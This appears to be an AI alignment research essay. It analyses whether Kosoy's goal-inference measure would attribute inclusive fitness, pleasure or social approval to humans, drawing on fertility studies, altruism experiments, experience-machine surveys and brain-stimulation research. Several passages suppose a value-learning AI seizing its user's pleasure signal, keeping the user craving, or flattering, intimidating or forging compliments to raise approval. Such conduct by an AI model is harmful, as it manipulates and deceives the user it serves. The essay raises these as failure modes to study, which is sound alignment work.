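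In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) describe the Albuquerque sample as opportunistic. Their own study followed 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their biological descendants born by the end of 2009. To combine the generations, they estimated how many more children each descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and number of children so far. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. A granddaughter who could expect one more child added 0.25 to her grandparent's score.

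The long-run fitness score rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children a person had, across the whole range and for people from richer and poorer families alike. The correlation between the two was 0.84. If having fewer children improved long-run fitness, the score would have peaked at some moderate number. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their long-run fitness.

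Children from small families did do better in other ways. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They also had higher incomes and were more likely to go to university. Some of these advantages lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren, but they didn't lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues conclude that, in modern societies, the behaviour that helps descendants prosper conflicts with the behaviour that increases their number.

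The study measured only direct fitness, so it missed the contribution of, for example, a childless aunt who paid for her nephews' upbringing. It was also observational. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, warn that such studies can hide the disadvantages of large families, because wealthier parents can afford both more children and better care for each. Still, the relationship in the Swedish data stayed linear within each social group and showed no sign of a downturn even in the largest families. Data covering a longer period support the same conclusion. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used Swiss genealogies to estimate the genetic contributions of 2,230 people about ten generations after their births, and found that lifetime reproductive success still influenced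 those contributions.

The Swedish results also show that a program for inclusive fitness would have to specify when to count descendants. On the long-run score, children of well-off parents did slightly better than children of unskilled manual workers. If we count only the great-grandchildren born by 2009, the ranking reverses, because the poorer families had their children younger and a larger share of their great-grandchildren had been born by then.

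Hopcroft partly defends the idea that people still maximise fitness. Fitness is relative, so a man with three children in a country where most men have one is increasing his share of the next generation. Hopcroft finds that richer men have more children than poorer men, even in very low-fertility societies, when studies look at men separately. This is evidence that status still helps men to reproduce, but it doesn't show that they have as many children as they could. Judging by the Swedish figures, most people could have had far more descendants by having more children.

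### An easier way to have as many children

The performance bits for fitness depend on the shortest policy that leaves as many descendants as the person does, not on how close the person comes to the maximum. Bringing up two children takes a great deal of skill, so fitness can still earn many bits unless there is an easier way to leave as many descendants.

Many men could have as many genetic children by following a simpler policy than their actual one. A sperm donor can have several without feeding, housing or teaching any of them. A policy of donating would still need enough language and social skill to get through a clinic's screening, but it could leave out the career, the marriage and eighteen years of parenting. Suppose a father's whole policy takes ten million bits to describe and the donating policy takes eight million. Fitness then gets at most eight million performance bits, while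 a goal that draws on everything he does could get up to ten million. That goal could be almost two million bits longer than fitness and still be the one inferred. Donating simplifies the policy less for women, because egg donation involves hormone treatment and a medical procedure and yields few eggs.

A policy aimed only at fitness needs the machinery for survival, but not everything people use to raise children and live the rest of their lives. This partly answers the argument that people's shared machinery makes all human goals score about the same.

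How much the shortcut counts depends on the beliefs we use to judge the policy. It may hardly matter under a bare Solomonoff prior, which gives very little probability to worlds with fertility clinics, but it matters a great deal under the beliefs of an adult who knows there is a clinic nearby. These beliefs also affect the result for people without children. Someone who has decided never to have any, and has no relatives to help, can expect a fitness of about zero. Doing nothing would achieve the same, so fitness earns almost no performance bits for that person. Kosoy's measure infers a goal for each user separately, so it might attribute fitness to some people and not to others.

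Contraception conflicts with the goal of inclusive fitness more clearly than a neglected clinic does, since people go to some trouble to get it. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why evolution produced minds with so many different desires, points out that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that sexual pleasure doesn't depend on checking whether the act could lead to a child. No one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

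But some low fertility is accidental. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that modern economies reward long education, so people postpone having children, and many then can't have as many as they wanted. Kaplan and Lancaster report that among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who hadn't finished high school had 2.77 children on average, and those with graduate degrees had 1.43. Some of that gap may reflect failed attempts to have more children, and that part is weak evidence about whether people want them.

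### The dispute over whether humans maximise fitness

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022), AI alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that people regularly trade fitness against other things they care about. In one thought experiment, you are offered an operation that would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that finds safe places with plenty of food more reliably than that enjoyment ever did. If losing your taste for art would make you less attractive to partners, the operation would also exactly offset that loss. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also asks whether parents would object to their children moving from biological bodies to silicon on the grounds that the children would no longer have genomes. Most parents who love their children would presumably go on loving them.

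Soares acknowledges one good counterargument, that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have produced it already. But he thinks his main point still holds, because living as a human doesn't feel like trying to maximise fitness.

*Some humans are fitness maximizers* is a direct rebuttal that treats maximising as a matter of degree, so a mediocre maximiser might rely on rough proxies or overlook the best option. Its writer later added *Deprecated* to the title and admitted being confused about what a maximiser is. A commenter seems right that parents care about their children for the children's own sake, and that although this care evolved because it spread genes, spreading genes isn't the parents' reason for caring.

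A commenter on Soares's essay gives a different reply. The commenter argues that if humans colonise the galaxy, they will have used their intelligence to increase their fitness far more than any other animal has. The commenter thinks this probably won't happen, but no other species has any prospect of doing it.

This reply is a bigger threat to Kosoy's measure than to Soares, who is mainly asking what people care about. The measure depends on how hard people are to match at a goal, and a person can be very hard to match at fitness without ever thinking about it. But we can infer little about the members of a species from its success. As Paternotte points out, a population of individuals who each maximise something can end up collectively worse off, and the reverse is possible too. An engineer who spends her life on rockets and has no children may help humanity to spread, but her genes will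 mostly not be among those that spread. To attribute inclusive fitness to her as a goal, we would need to show that she did well at spreading the genes in her own body.

The measure also counts the hypothetical situations in Soares's thought experiments. How much they matter depends on how the definition caps the number of gene copies. If a trillion copies is worth a trillion times as much as one, even a very small chance of a genuine offer to make a trillion copies of someone's genes could outweigh the rest of that person's life. A short policy that accepted all such offers would then score as high on fitness as someone who refuses them, and fitness would lose most of its performance bits. If the cap were a hundred copies, the refusals would hardly matter.

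*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that both sides often misstate the question by saying that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. It calls this technically incorrect because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. If so, there may never have been an original goal that people now fail to pursue. That would undermine one reason to expect fitness to describe people's goals well, but it wouldn't change how fitness scores as an inferred goal, because the score depends on behaviour rather than history.

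A commenter under Soares's essay describes how evolutionary psychologists came to a similar view. Before the 1980s, researchers often modelled animals as fitness maximisers, but few took this literally. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this with a model in which animals have many specialised adaptations, each tracking something that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or territory.

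### Fitness with mistaken beliefs

So far we have assumed that people know what their actions lead to. Without that assumption, the case for inferring fitness as their goal becomes much stronger, because we can then use Kosoy's full measure to infer mistaken beliefs along with the goal.

Suppose goal inference pairs the goal of inclusive fitness with the belief that the world is still the one our ancestors lived in. Overeating then makes sense because food may soon run out, and sex with a condom makes sense because sex in that world leads to children. The belief also explains why people would refuse Soares's offers, since among foragers anyone who promises to kill you and then spread your genes is lying.

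It may not matter much for prediction whether we attribute to a person the single goal of genetic fitness, combined with mistaken beliefs, or a long list of ordinary wants. It matters a great deal for value learning, because a system like the one Kosoy proposes would pursue the user's goal with its own, more accurate beliefs. If it inferred that the goal was fitness, it would keep the wish for descendants, discard the mistaken belief about condoms, and try to spread the user's genes.

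The number of bits needed to encode the mistaken belief depends on how it is specified. A program could specify the ancestral environment by its place in the universe's history. Picking out one planet among, say, $10^{24}$ takes about 80 bits, and picking out one century in 14 billion years takes another 27. The laws of physics would add more, and if history depends on chance events, the program might have to include the outcomes of a great many of them. Without those outcomes, the whole belief could take only a few thousand bits.

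However, a purely ancestral belief fits modern behaviour only because it makes that behaviour irrelevant. An agent that is certain it lives among foragers gives no probability to supermarkets, clinics or condoms, so nothing it does with them affects its expected fitness. The same is true of modern skills such as reading, driving, handling money and doing a job. These are part of an adult's policy, but a policy that only had to match that adult on the savanna could leave them all out. If they account for three million bits of the adult's policy, this interpretation loses roughly three million performance bits, and the loss grows as a person learns more from modern life.

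To recover those bits, the belief has to describe a world that looks modern but in which actions have ancestral consequences, and specify which modern things stand for which ancestral ones. A fizzy drink might count as ripe fruit, and a promotion at work as higher rank in the band. 200 such correspondences at 30 bits each would take 6,000 bits. But a utility function that lists people's wants needs much the same information. "Wants rank" and "believes that rank leads to descendants, and wants descendants" produce the same choices, because we can infer at most the product of utility and probability from behaviour. Moving the information from the goal to the beliefs therefore doesn't shorten the description by itself. The fitness interpretation is shorter only if we can work out the wants and their strengths from a compact description of ancestral life instead of listing them.

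The economists Rayo and Robson, in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why we evolved such wants instead of wanting only offspring and treating food as a means to that end. An SFU seminar abstract with the same title explains this by the different information available to selection and to individuals. Over a very long history, selection can build in the fact that food is good for fitness, which no individual lives long enough to discover, while the individual knows where the food is today. If people have an inborn want for food and use their local knowledge to get it, they can make the choice that is best for their genes without knowing why it is best.

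The theory makes it plausible that people have many separate wants and that these share a common source, which the fitness interpretation requires. But Rayo and Robson reject the common view that the strength of each want is proportional to its contribution to fitness, arguing that this is inaccurate when information is imperfect. To infer people's wants from fitness, we would therefore have to know what our ancestors could find out as well as what was good for them.

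Contraception is hard to explain with any simple version of the mistaken belief. Couples who buy condoms must know that they work, because otherwise they would have no reason to buy them. Someone maximising fitness might still use condoms to space out births. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe evidence that among !Kung hunter-gatherers, children born soon after a sibling were more likely to die, and a parent who expected such conditions might wait. But that parent would stop using contraception once the youngest child was old enough, and wouldn't get a vasectomy after two children.

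Hillard Kaplan's account of low fertility suggests a better version. As Goodman and colleagues summarise it, people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because until recently wealth and status closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. A parent who believed this was still true would have two children and spend heavily on their schooling, as many parents do. The belief was once roughly true, and the mistake is small. "Status multiplies descendants as it used to" might take a hundred bits or so to specify, and it would account for much of the low fertility in the Swedish study.

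The belief doesn't account for people who choose to have no children, or for men who don't donate sperm even though donating would take nothing away from the schooling of the children they already have. In *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF*, a commenter argues that real fitness maximisers would have seized on reproductive technology soon after its invention and aimed for hundreds of thousands of children. The belief could be extended to cover this, perhaps by adding that only the children one brings up count as one's own, which would add a few bits to its description.

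People who understand evolution are harder to explain as pursuing fitness. A biologist might teach the Swedish results, know that more children would mean more descendants, and still stop at one. In Kosoy's measure, an agent has a single set of beliefs and updates it on what it observes. The biologist predicts birth rates correctly and knows how contraceptives work. To keep fitness as the goal, we would have to suppose that these accurate beliefs have no effect when the biologist plans a family. If the biologist wants something else, we need no such exception, because learning that a want no longer serves fitness is no reason to give it up.

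But this exception may not add much length either. "Reason normally, except about your own reproduction" might take another hundred bits, which is negligible if reflective values take millions more bits to describe than fitness. Better evidence against the fitness interpretation is the skill people put into pursuits that wouldn't spread their genes even if the mistaken beliefs were true. The biologist may have spent thirty years getting good at chess problems that nobody else sees, or may compare charities carefully before sending money anonymously to strangers on another continent. A policy could do as well as the biologist at spreading genes without any of these pursuits. We could add the belief that chess problems lead to grandchildren, and a similar one for anonymous gifts, but every pursuit would need its own false belief. Together, these beliefs would contain a full description of the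 biologist's values, with a false claim about how each one spreads genes.

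## Pleasure as the inferred human goal

Pleasure explains thirty years spent on chess problems much more easily than inclusive fitness does. It accompanies most of what people choose to do, including activities that produce no descendants, so it has far fewer everyday conflict cases. It may also be much shorter to describe. A program for fitness has to recognise genes out in the world, whereas pleasure, or some signal that stands for it, is already in the person's head. A goal that can refer to that signal directly may take only a few dozen bits.

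An AI system that inferred this goal would have an obvious way to serve its user: taking control of their pleasure signal and increasing it. This probably makes pleasure the most dangerous of the three candidate human goals (the third is approval). But the length of the goal's description depends on where we draw the boundary between the person and the rest of the world.

### Where a person's inputs begin

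A policy turns inputs into outputs, so before we can apply Kosoy's measure to a person, we have to decide what that person's inputs and outputs are. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether they are light on the retina and muscle contractions, electrical potentials at the surface of the brain, or potentials at the surface of the cortex alone. She also asks whether inner monologue counts.

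If we draw the boundary at the senses, no input directly measures pleasure, so a utility function for pleasure has to compute it from sights, sounds and tastes. For example, cake is pleasant unless the person has just eaten three slices, and a letter is pleasant if it comes from one particular friend. The function would need a working model of how this person's brain turns experience into pleasure. That model could easily take millions of bits, and much of it would repeat what a list of the person's ordinary wants would contain.

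Suppose we draw the boundary around the cortex and treat the deeper structures that send it reward signals as part of the outside world. (This is crude anatomy, since parts of the cortex are involved in pleasure too.) The signals are then inputs like any others, and "maximize the total on this channel" is a pointer goal. Picking one channel out of a million takes 20 bits, and defining a total over time might take 30 more. The goal stays 50 bits long whatever the person enjoys. If their reflective values take a million bits to describe, those values need a lead of almost a million performance bits to be inferred instead.

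Moving the boundary inwards also makes the reward signal an input, so the policy has to cover histories in which that signal follows the wrong things. For example, it might rise whenever the person stacks stones and fall whenever their children laugh. A list of ordinary wants predicts that the person would leave the stones alone, but a brain that learns from its reward signal would presumably learn to stack them, as the pointer goal predicts. If the boundary is at the senses, the brain's wiring is part of the agent, so these histories don't arise and can't support pleasure as the inferred goal.

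Something a little like this happens to some people with Parkinson's disease who take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on receptors in the brain's reward system. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in about 17 per cent of those on the drugs, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Interfering with the signal seems to change what some people pursue, although most patients on the drugs did not have these problems.

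The goal also has to name the right channel. Many dopamine neurons seem to report prediction errors, meaning how much better or worse things turn out than expected. In the standard model from reinforcement learning, the error at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the future reward that the learner expects from situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If we add up the discounted errors, almost all the expectations cancel:

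$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\delta_t=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t-V(s_0).$$

The agent can't change its starting expectation, so maximising the errors is equivalent to maximising the rewards as long as $V$ stays fixed. But people's expectations change as they learn. An agent that pursued this channel would gain by lowering its expectations between pleasant surprises, and few people seem to do this.

There may be no neutral way to choose the agent's boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. They borrow an example from Nan Jiang, in which a learning algorithm uses a neural network to process its observations. We could count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the choice can change even basic quantities such as the optimal policy.

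Kosoy hopes her protocol's search for agents will find the boundary, so that nobody has to choose it by hand. She suspects that one version of the measure would treat some of a person's mental life as input and output. That might be right, but such a boundary could also turn a reward signal into an input.

The search might even find two agents in one person: the whole brain, and the cortex alone, with reward as an outside input. Both would be in the same tight causal loop with the AI system. Kosoy's protocol discards any hypothesis that contains more than one user, so, taken literally, it might discard every accurate description of the person. Keeping only the higher-scoring agent would fix that, but that agent might be the cortex, with pleasure as its reward.

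Kosoy criticises Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's intelligence measure for assuming that reward is one of the agent's observations, which she calls a very restrictive choice. She thinks people arguably care about things they never observe, such as how many others have malaria. Drawing the boundary at the senses doesn't protect such goals if the utility function still depends only on observations. Kosoy considers a simple design in which the AI system sees everything its user sees and optimises the user's utility function, and objects that "it is an experience machine". For example, if a parent's goal is defined by what the parent sees of their children, a good enough forgery would satisfy it.

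### Psychological hedonism and the argument from simplicity

Philosophers debated whether pleasure is a universal goal long before anyone tried to infer goals by algorithm. Psychological hedonism, whose best-known defender is Jeremy Bentham, is the theory that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "ultimately" with an example. Someone who wants an espresso, and believes that the best ones are on Main Street, comes to want to go there. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental because it comes from another desire plus a belief, while an ultimate desire doesn't come from this kind of reasoning. Hedonists accept that people want friends, justice and espresso, but think they want all of these as means to pleasure.

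In the 1720s Bishop Joseph Butler objected that pleasure usually depends on wanting something else first. Eating is pleasant if we want food, and winning is pleasant if we care about the game. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that this shows only that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating. The desire for food could still come from an earlier desire for pleasure, together with a belief that eating brings it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two answers to Sober, but he thinks Butler's argument still has value because it guards against concluding that people wanted enjoyment just because they enjoy getting what they want.

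Butler's objection is stronger when read as a point about description length. If what pleases people depends on their particular desires, a program that specifies what pleases them must include those desires, so it won't be much shorter than a list of them. The program can leave the desires out only if it can read pleasure from a channel.

Hedonists also claim that their theory is simpler, because it gives people one ultimate desire instead of many. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, reject the broader theory that people are always ultimately self-interested, but they concede that its advocates have "elegance and parsimony on their side". Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson don't concede this. When a mother helps her child, a pluralist, who thinks people have several ultimate desires, would say she wants pleasure and also wants her child to do well. A hedonist would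 say she wants pleasure and believes that helping her child will bring it. The hedonist's account has one fewer desire but one more belief, so it isn't clear which account is simpler.

For description length, the answer depends on whether the beliefs count toward that length. Kosoy's full measure subtracts the joint length of the goal and the beliefs, so a belief the agent must have from the start adds bits, just as a desire does. But beliefs it learns from experience add almost none, because a general learner would reach them from the same observations.

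Suppose a person has 200 wants that take 30 bits each to describe, or 6,000 bits in all. If the reward signal is an input, the person can find out by trying them that 180 of these things feel good. Describing the person as a hedonist then takes 650 bits: 50 for the reward channel and 600 for the other 20 wants, such as milk, which a newborn can't wait to learn about. If the reward signal isn't an input, observations never directly reveal what feels good, so the description has to include all 200 wants. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore still applies if we draw the agent's boundary at the senses, but mostly fails if we draw it at the cortex.

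Even if people learn what to want from pleasure, they may not go on wanting it for the sake of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal by Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz to separate what a desire is for from the process that produced it. A child whom adults reward for kindness may come to want other people to be well for their own sake, and that desire is altruistic in content although a reward produced it. (The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues similarly that reward need not become a trained system's goal.)

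A utility function can represent this too. "Value whatever this person learned to want from the rewards of their first twenty years" is another pointer goal. Its learning rule makes it longer than the goal of maximising the channel, perhaps by a thousand bits, but it is still far shorter than a list of wants. For most of life the two pointer goals would lead to the same choices. They would lead to different ones if someone offered pleasure to an adult but none of the other things the adult had learned to want.

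### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson and Shaw describe how people ordinarily tell one ultimate goal from another. In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, and Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, walks coolly past Frank and invites John. Frank now knows that she wanted to go to the concert, because he has seen what she does when she can go without his help.

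The psychologist Daniel Batson used the same method to study why people help. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, so people might help only to stop feeling bad. If so, leaving should relieve that feeling just as well. In an experiment published in 1981, 44 students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of a woman called Elaine struggling to bear electric shocks. It was a scripted recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. An experimenter then asked whether the student would take her place. Some students could leave if they refused, while the rest would have to watch eight more trials.

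To vary the students' sympathy, Batson's team showed them a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were very similar to some students' own answers and very different from others'.

| | Agreed to help if free to leave | Agreed to help if they had to keep watching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

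Most of the students who felt little in common with Elaine left if they could. Almost all of those who felt similar to her agreed to take her place, even though they too could have escaped the sight of her distress.

By 1991, Batson and Shaw could cite more than 20 experiments against self-interested explanations of helping. In one, students who volunteered to take over someone's shocks first had to pass a test, and the experimenters told some of them that most people failed it. Anyone who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then not try very hard. Unsympathetic students did worse when they thought the test was hard to pass, while sympathetic students did better. In another experiment, students expected to be able to spare someone from shocks, but some learned that the threat had gone away by chance. The sympathetic students' moods improved more when the person was safe, whether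 or not they had helped.

The effect has limits. When the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even sympathetic students tended to leave if they could. This fits hedonism as well as it fits an altruistic desire that fear of pain can outweigh. A later study, *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, found that a common perspective-taking exercise made no difference to how much people then gave in a game where one player divides real money with another.

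The most serious objection is that walking out of the room may not end the discomfort. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sympathetic students might expect to keep being troubled by Elaine after they leave, while the others expect to forget her. For them, helping would then be the better way to feel good. Eric Stocks and colleagues later tested this by leading some students to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. The sympathetic students among them still helped. But a hedonist can always suggest another inner reward, such as feeling good about having decided to help.

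The outcome of this argument hardly matters for goal inference, because a few mild shocks barely change a lifetime's pleasure, and people already miss a great deal of pleasure through laziness and bad planning. A policy that gets as much pleasure as a kind student does is barely simpler than one that gets as much as a selfish student does. Pleasure would lose many performance bits only in a case where the person gives up a lot of it.

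### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described such a case in 1974. A machine could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would think it was all real. Nozick believed that most of us wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it.

Most people do say they would refuse, but perhaps not for Nozick's reasons. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains their refusal. When he later put Nozick's question to students, 84 per cent chose reality. He also asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither option was the status quo. Respondents were almost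 evenly divided on what the stranger should do.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and that they could stay or return to their real lives. Each of three groups, with 24 students in each, heard something different about the life outside:

| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---:|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
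| No details | 46% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued contact with reality above all else, most of the second group should have left. If they cared only about pleasure, Monaco should have been more tempting than an unknown life. With so few students, the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is only one person, so the last two rows are weak evidence of what Monaco was worth to them. But about half of the students in both groups stayed, which suggests that inertia explains much of the original result.

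The students might also have been thinking of the people they knew. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which may be a rational reason to stay where they are. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other possible distortions, including doubts that the machine would work and horror at the way Nozick describes it.

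Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with two less drastic offers: a pill that gives people pleasant experiences and a pill that improves how they function. About 29 per cent of participants would accept the machine, but 53 per cent would take the experience pill. Some people evidently object more to the wires and tank than to the false experiences.

These results weaken Nozick's argument that reality matters in itself, but they don't restore pleasure as the inferred goal. The score for pleasure depends on how much pleasure a person gives up, and someone who refuses the machine out of inertia gives up as much as someone who refuses it on principle. A greater weakness is that all of this evidence comes from surveys, while the measure depends on what a person would do if they really got the offer. Nobody knows how well survey answers predict that.

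### Electrodes, wanting and liking

Some animals and a few people have had access to something like Nozick's machine. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current into parts of their own brains. Olds later saw rates of up to 5,000 presses an hour. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, but rats with electrodes in the septal area ate enough to live.

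The starving rats behaved much as "maximise this channel" predicts. When the signal and the food came apart, they followed the signal.

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a 24-year-old patient, known as B-19, a device for stimulating his own brain. In one three-hour session B-19 used it about 1,500 times, and he protested when Heath's team took it away. The experiment was part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation, which would be indefensible today. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back.

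Heath thought his patients were feeling intense pleasure, but another patient's account sounds more like craving than enjoyment. He said the current made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came, and that he pressed the button so frantically because he was trying to get there.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated the two in rats. Rats react to tastes with their faces much as human babies do, licking at something sweet and gaping at something bitter, so he could measure how much they liked a taste without making them work for it. With Terry Robinson, he destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have died without tube feeding, but they still licked at sugar as much as before. Berridge calls what they lost "wanting" and what they kept "liking".

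Wanting can also rise without liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but they showed no more enjoyment of sugar during the stimulation and, if anything, more disgust. In a later experiment, Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, which the rats hated. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled at it, although they had never tasted salt in that state and had only unpleasant memories of it.

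A goal-inference system could therefore find that the channel with the most influence on behaviour carries wanting. If it took wanting to be the user's goal, it might keep the user permanently craving. This would be worse than an experience machine, which would at least give the user pleasant experiences.

It would also probably be false of most people. A strong craving makes people chase what is in front of them, but few people plan their lives to have more cravings. Smokers buy nicotine patches to have fewer. Portenoy's patient spent most of her time raising the signal, but she also asked other people to stop her. Kosoy's measure has to fit one utility function to both behaviours, and neither "maximise the signal" nor "be free of the device" fits both well.

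### Refusing one enormous offer

To work out how much a single refusal could count, suppose the rest of a person's life will contain between 0 and 100 units of pleasure, depending on how they live. Someone may offer them a machine worth 1,000 units, and they would refuse. Let $q$ be the probability of this offer under the beliefs we use to judge policies.

A policy that accepts the offer can expect at least $1{,}000q$ units, even if it gets no pleasure from anything else. The person who refuses can expect at most 100. So every policy that accepts will do better than the person if

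$$1{,}000q>100,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>0.1.$$

If half of all random policies accept, then at least half do better at pleasure than this person does. In the version of the measure that draws policies at random, pleasure then earns at most

$$-\log_2\tfrac12=1$$

performance bit. Its description takes 50 bits even as a pointer, so its score is at most −49, and all the person's skill at finding good restaurants and avoiding pain makes no difference. Kosoy's preferred version replaces the one bit with the length of the shortest policy that gets the offer and says yes. If the offer comes to everyone and "always say yes" takes ten bits, pleasure scores −40.

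This depends heavily on how often the agent believes such offers occur. If the person thinks there is one chance in a million, the offer adds only 0.001 units to the expected value of a policy of accepting, which makes up for almost nothing. The offer would have to be worth more than 100 million units to have the same effect. Brains can presumably feel only so much pleasure, so a machine might make life ten times as pleasant but surely not a million times. With a realistic limit, the argument works only for the very few people who think the offer is quite likely.

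Heroin is a much more common offer, and most people turn it down. But they could be refusing it for the sake of pleasure, because they expect addiction to make the rest of their lives miserable.

The calculation also assumes that random policies get as far as the offer. A policy that leads to death at age five can't accept a machine at thirty. Suppose a person's whole policy takes ten million bits to describe, and seven million are enough to stay alive, understand the offer and accept it. Pleasure can then still score up to seven million performance bits. The refusal lowers its score by at most three million, though that might be enough for a longer goal to win.

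The argument also applies to goals other than pleasure. Suppose someone lives for pleasure but panics at the sight of the tank. The refusal lowers the score for pleasure just as much as a principled refusal would, so the measure might wrongly assign this person some other goal. Or suppose someone would, on careful reflection, care enormously about the lives of strangers, but throws away a letter offering a cheap and certain way to save thousands of them. If this person considered such letters likely enough, a random policy that accepted the offer would serve their reflective values better than the person does, and those values would also score about one bit.

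## Social approval as the inferred human goal

Perhaps people ultimately want other people's approval. Someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine might be thinking of what their friends would say about a life spent in a tank. A wish for approval could also explain why people train for respectable careers, why they give when a neighbour comes round collecting, and why men used to fight duels, which were unpleasant and didn't help them pass on their genes.

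### Praise and praiseworthiness

It is easy to run three different goals together here. A person may want others to approve of them, may want to believe that others do, or may want to deserve it. The same conduct usually serves all three, but not always:

| Choice | Brings approval | Brings belief in approval | Makes approval deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take credit for a colleague's discovery, undetected | Yes | Yes | No |
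| Take a pill that makes you think everyone admires you | No | Yes | No |
| Finish a great book that nobody will read until you are dead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secretly pay off a stranger's debt | No | No | Yes |

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want to be praiseworthy for its own sake, not only as a way to get praise. "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely," he wrote, meaning worthy of love. Praise for something we didn't do gives most of us little satisfaction, because it is really praise for somebody else. Smith acknowledged exceptions, such as the liar who enjoys applause for adventures he made up.

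People have also died for fame they would not live to enjoy. Smith saw little difference between approval that comes only after we die and approval that would come if everyone knew the facts. Anyone who agrees with him has moved from wanting approval to wanting to deserve it.

According to Smith, we judge whether we deserve approval by trying to see ourselves as an impartial and well-informed spectator would, and by applying the standards we use to judge other people. This is close to asking what we would endorse after informed and careful thought. The answers could still differ, since someone might admire monks but never want to be one, however long they reflected. But an AI system that inferred that its user wants to deserve approval would have found a goal that is fairly short to describe and close to the user's reflective values.

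It would do much worse with the other two goals. To increase the approval its user gets, it could flatter some of the people around the user and frighten off others. To increase the user's belief in that approval, it would only have to forge compliments.

The basic version of Kosoy's measure can't fully distinguish the goal of getting a real ovation from the goal of getting something that looks like one, because a perfect fake looks the same to the performer. It can distinguish them if the performer hired the audience, since hiring them is one of the performer's own actions.

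### How long the goal is

If the inputs include a reward channel, pleasure might take 50 bits to describe. Approval takes more because a program has to find other minds in the world, distinguish approval from fear or politeness, and specify whose approval counts. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, so naming 150 acquaintances individually would take about 5,000 bits. "The people this person meets most often" is a much shorter description, but it gives too much weight to people like the bus driver and leaves out a dead father whose approval may still matter.

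The goal may also need separate weights for praise and blame. Smith noticed that undeserved blame can badly hurt people who take no pleasure in undeserved praise. He describes Jean Calas, who was executed in Toulouse for murdering his son, though he was innocent. As Smith tells it, Calas seemed to mind the disgrace more than the cruelty of the punishment.

As with fitness, a few thousand bits might cover all this, but that is a guess. Kosoy's physicalist version might need fewer, since it suits goals about minds.

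A list of everything people approve of would be far longer than a goal that points to their approval. The list would have to include how late to arrive for dinner and when it is acceptable to laugh at a funeral, which vary with the country and the people present. A pointer goal can omit these details because it refers to other people's judgments.

Approval should also score many performance bits, because being well liked takes language, tact, a memory for who has quarrelled with whom, and usually some competence at a job. There is no obvious shortcut to approval comparable to the sperm clinic for fitness.

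### What people do in secret

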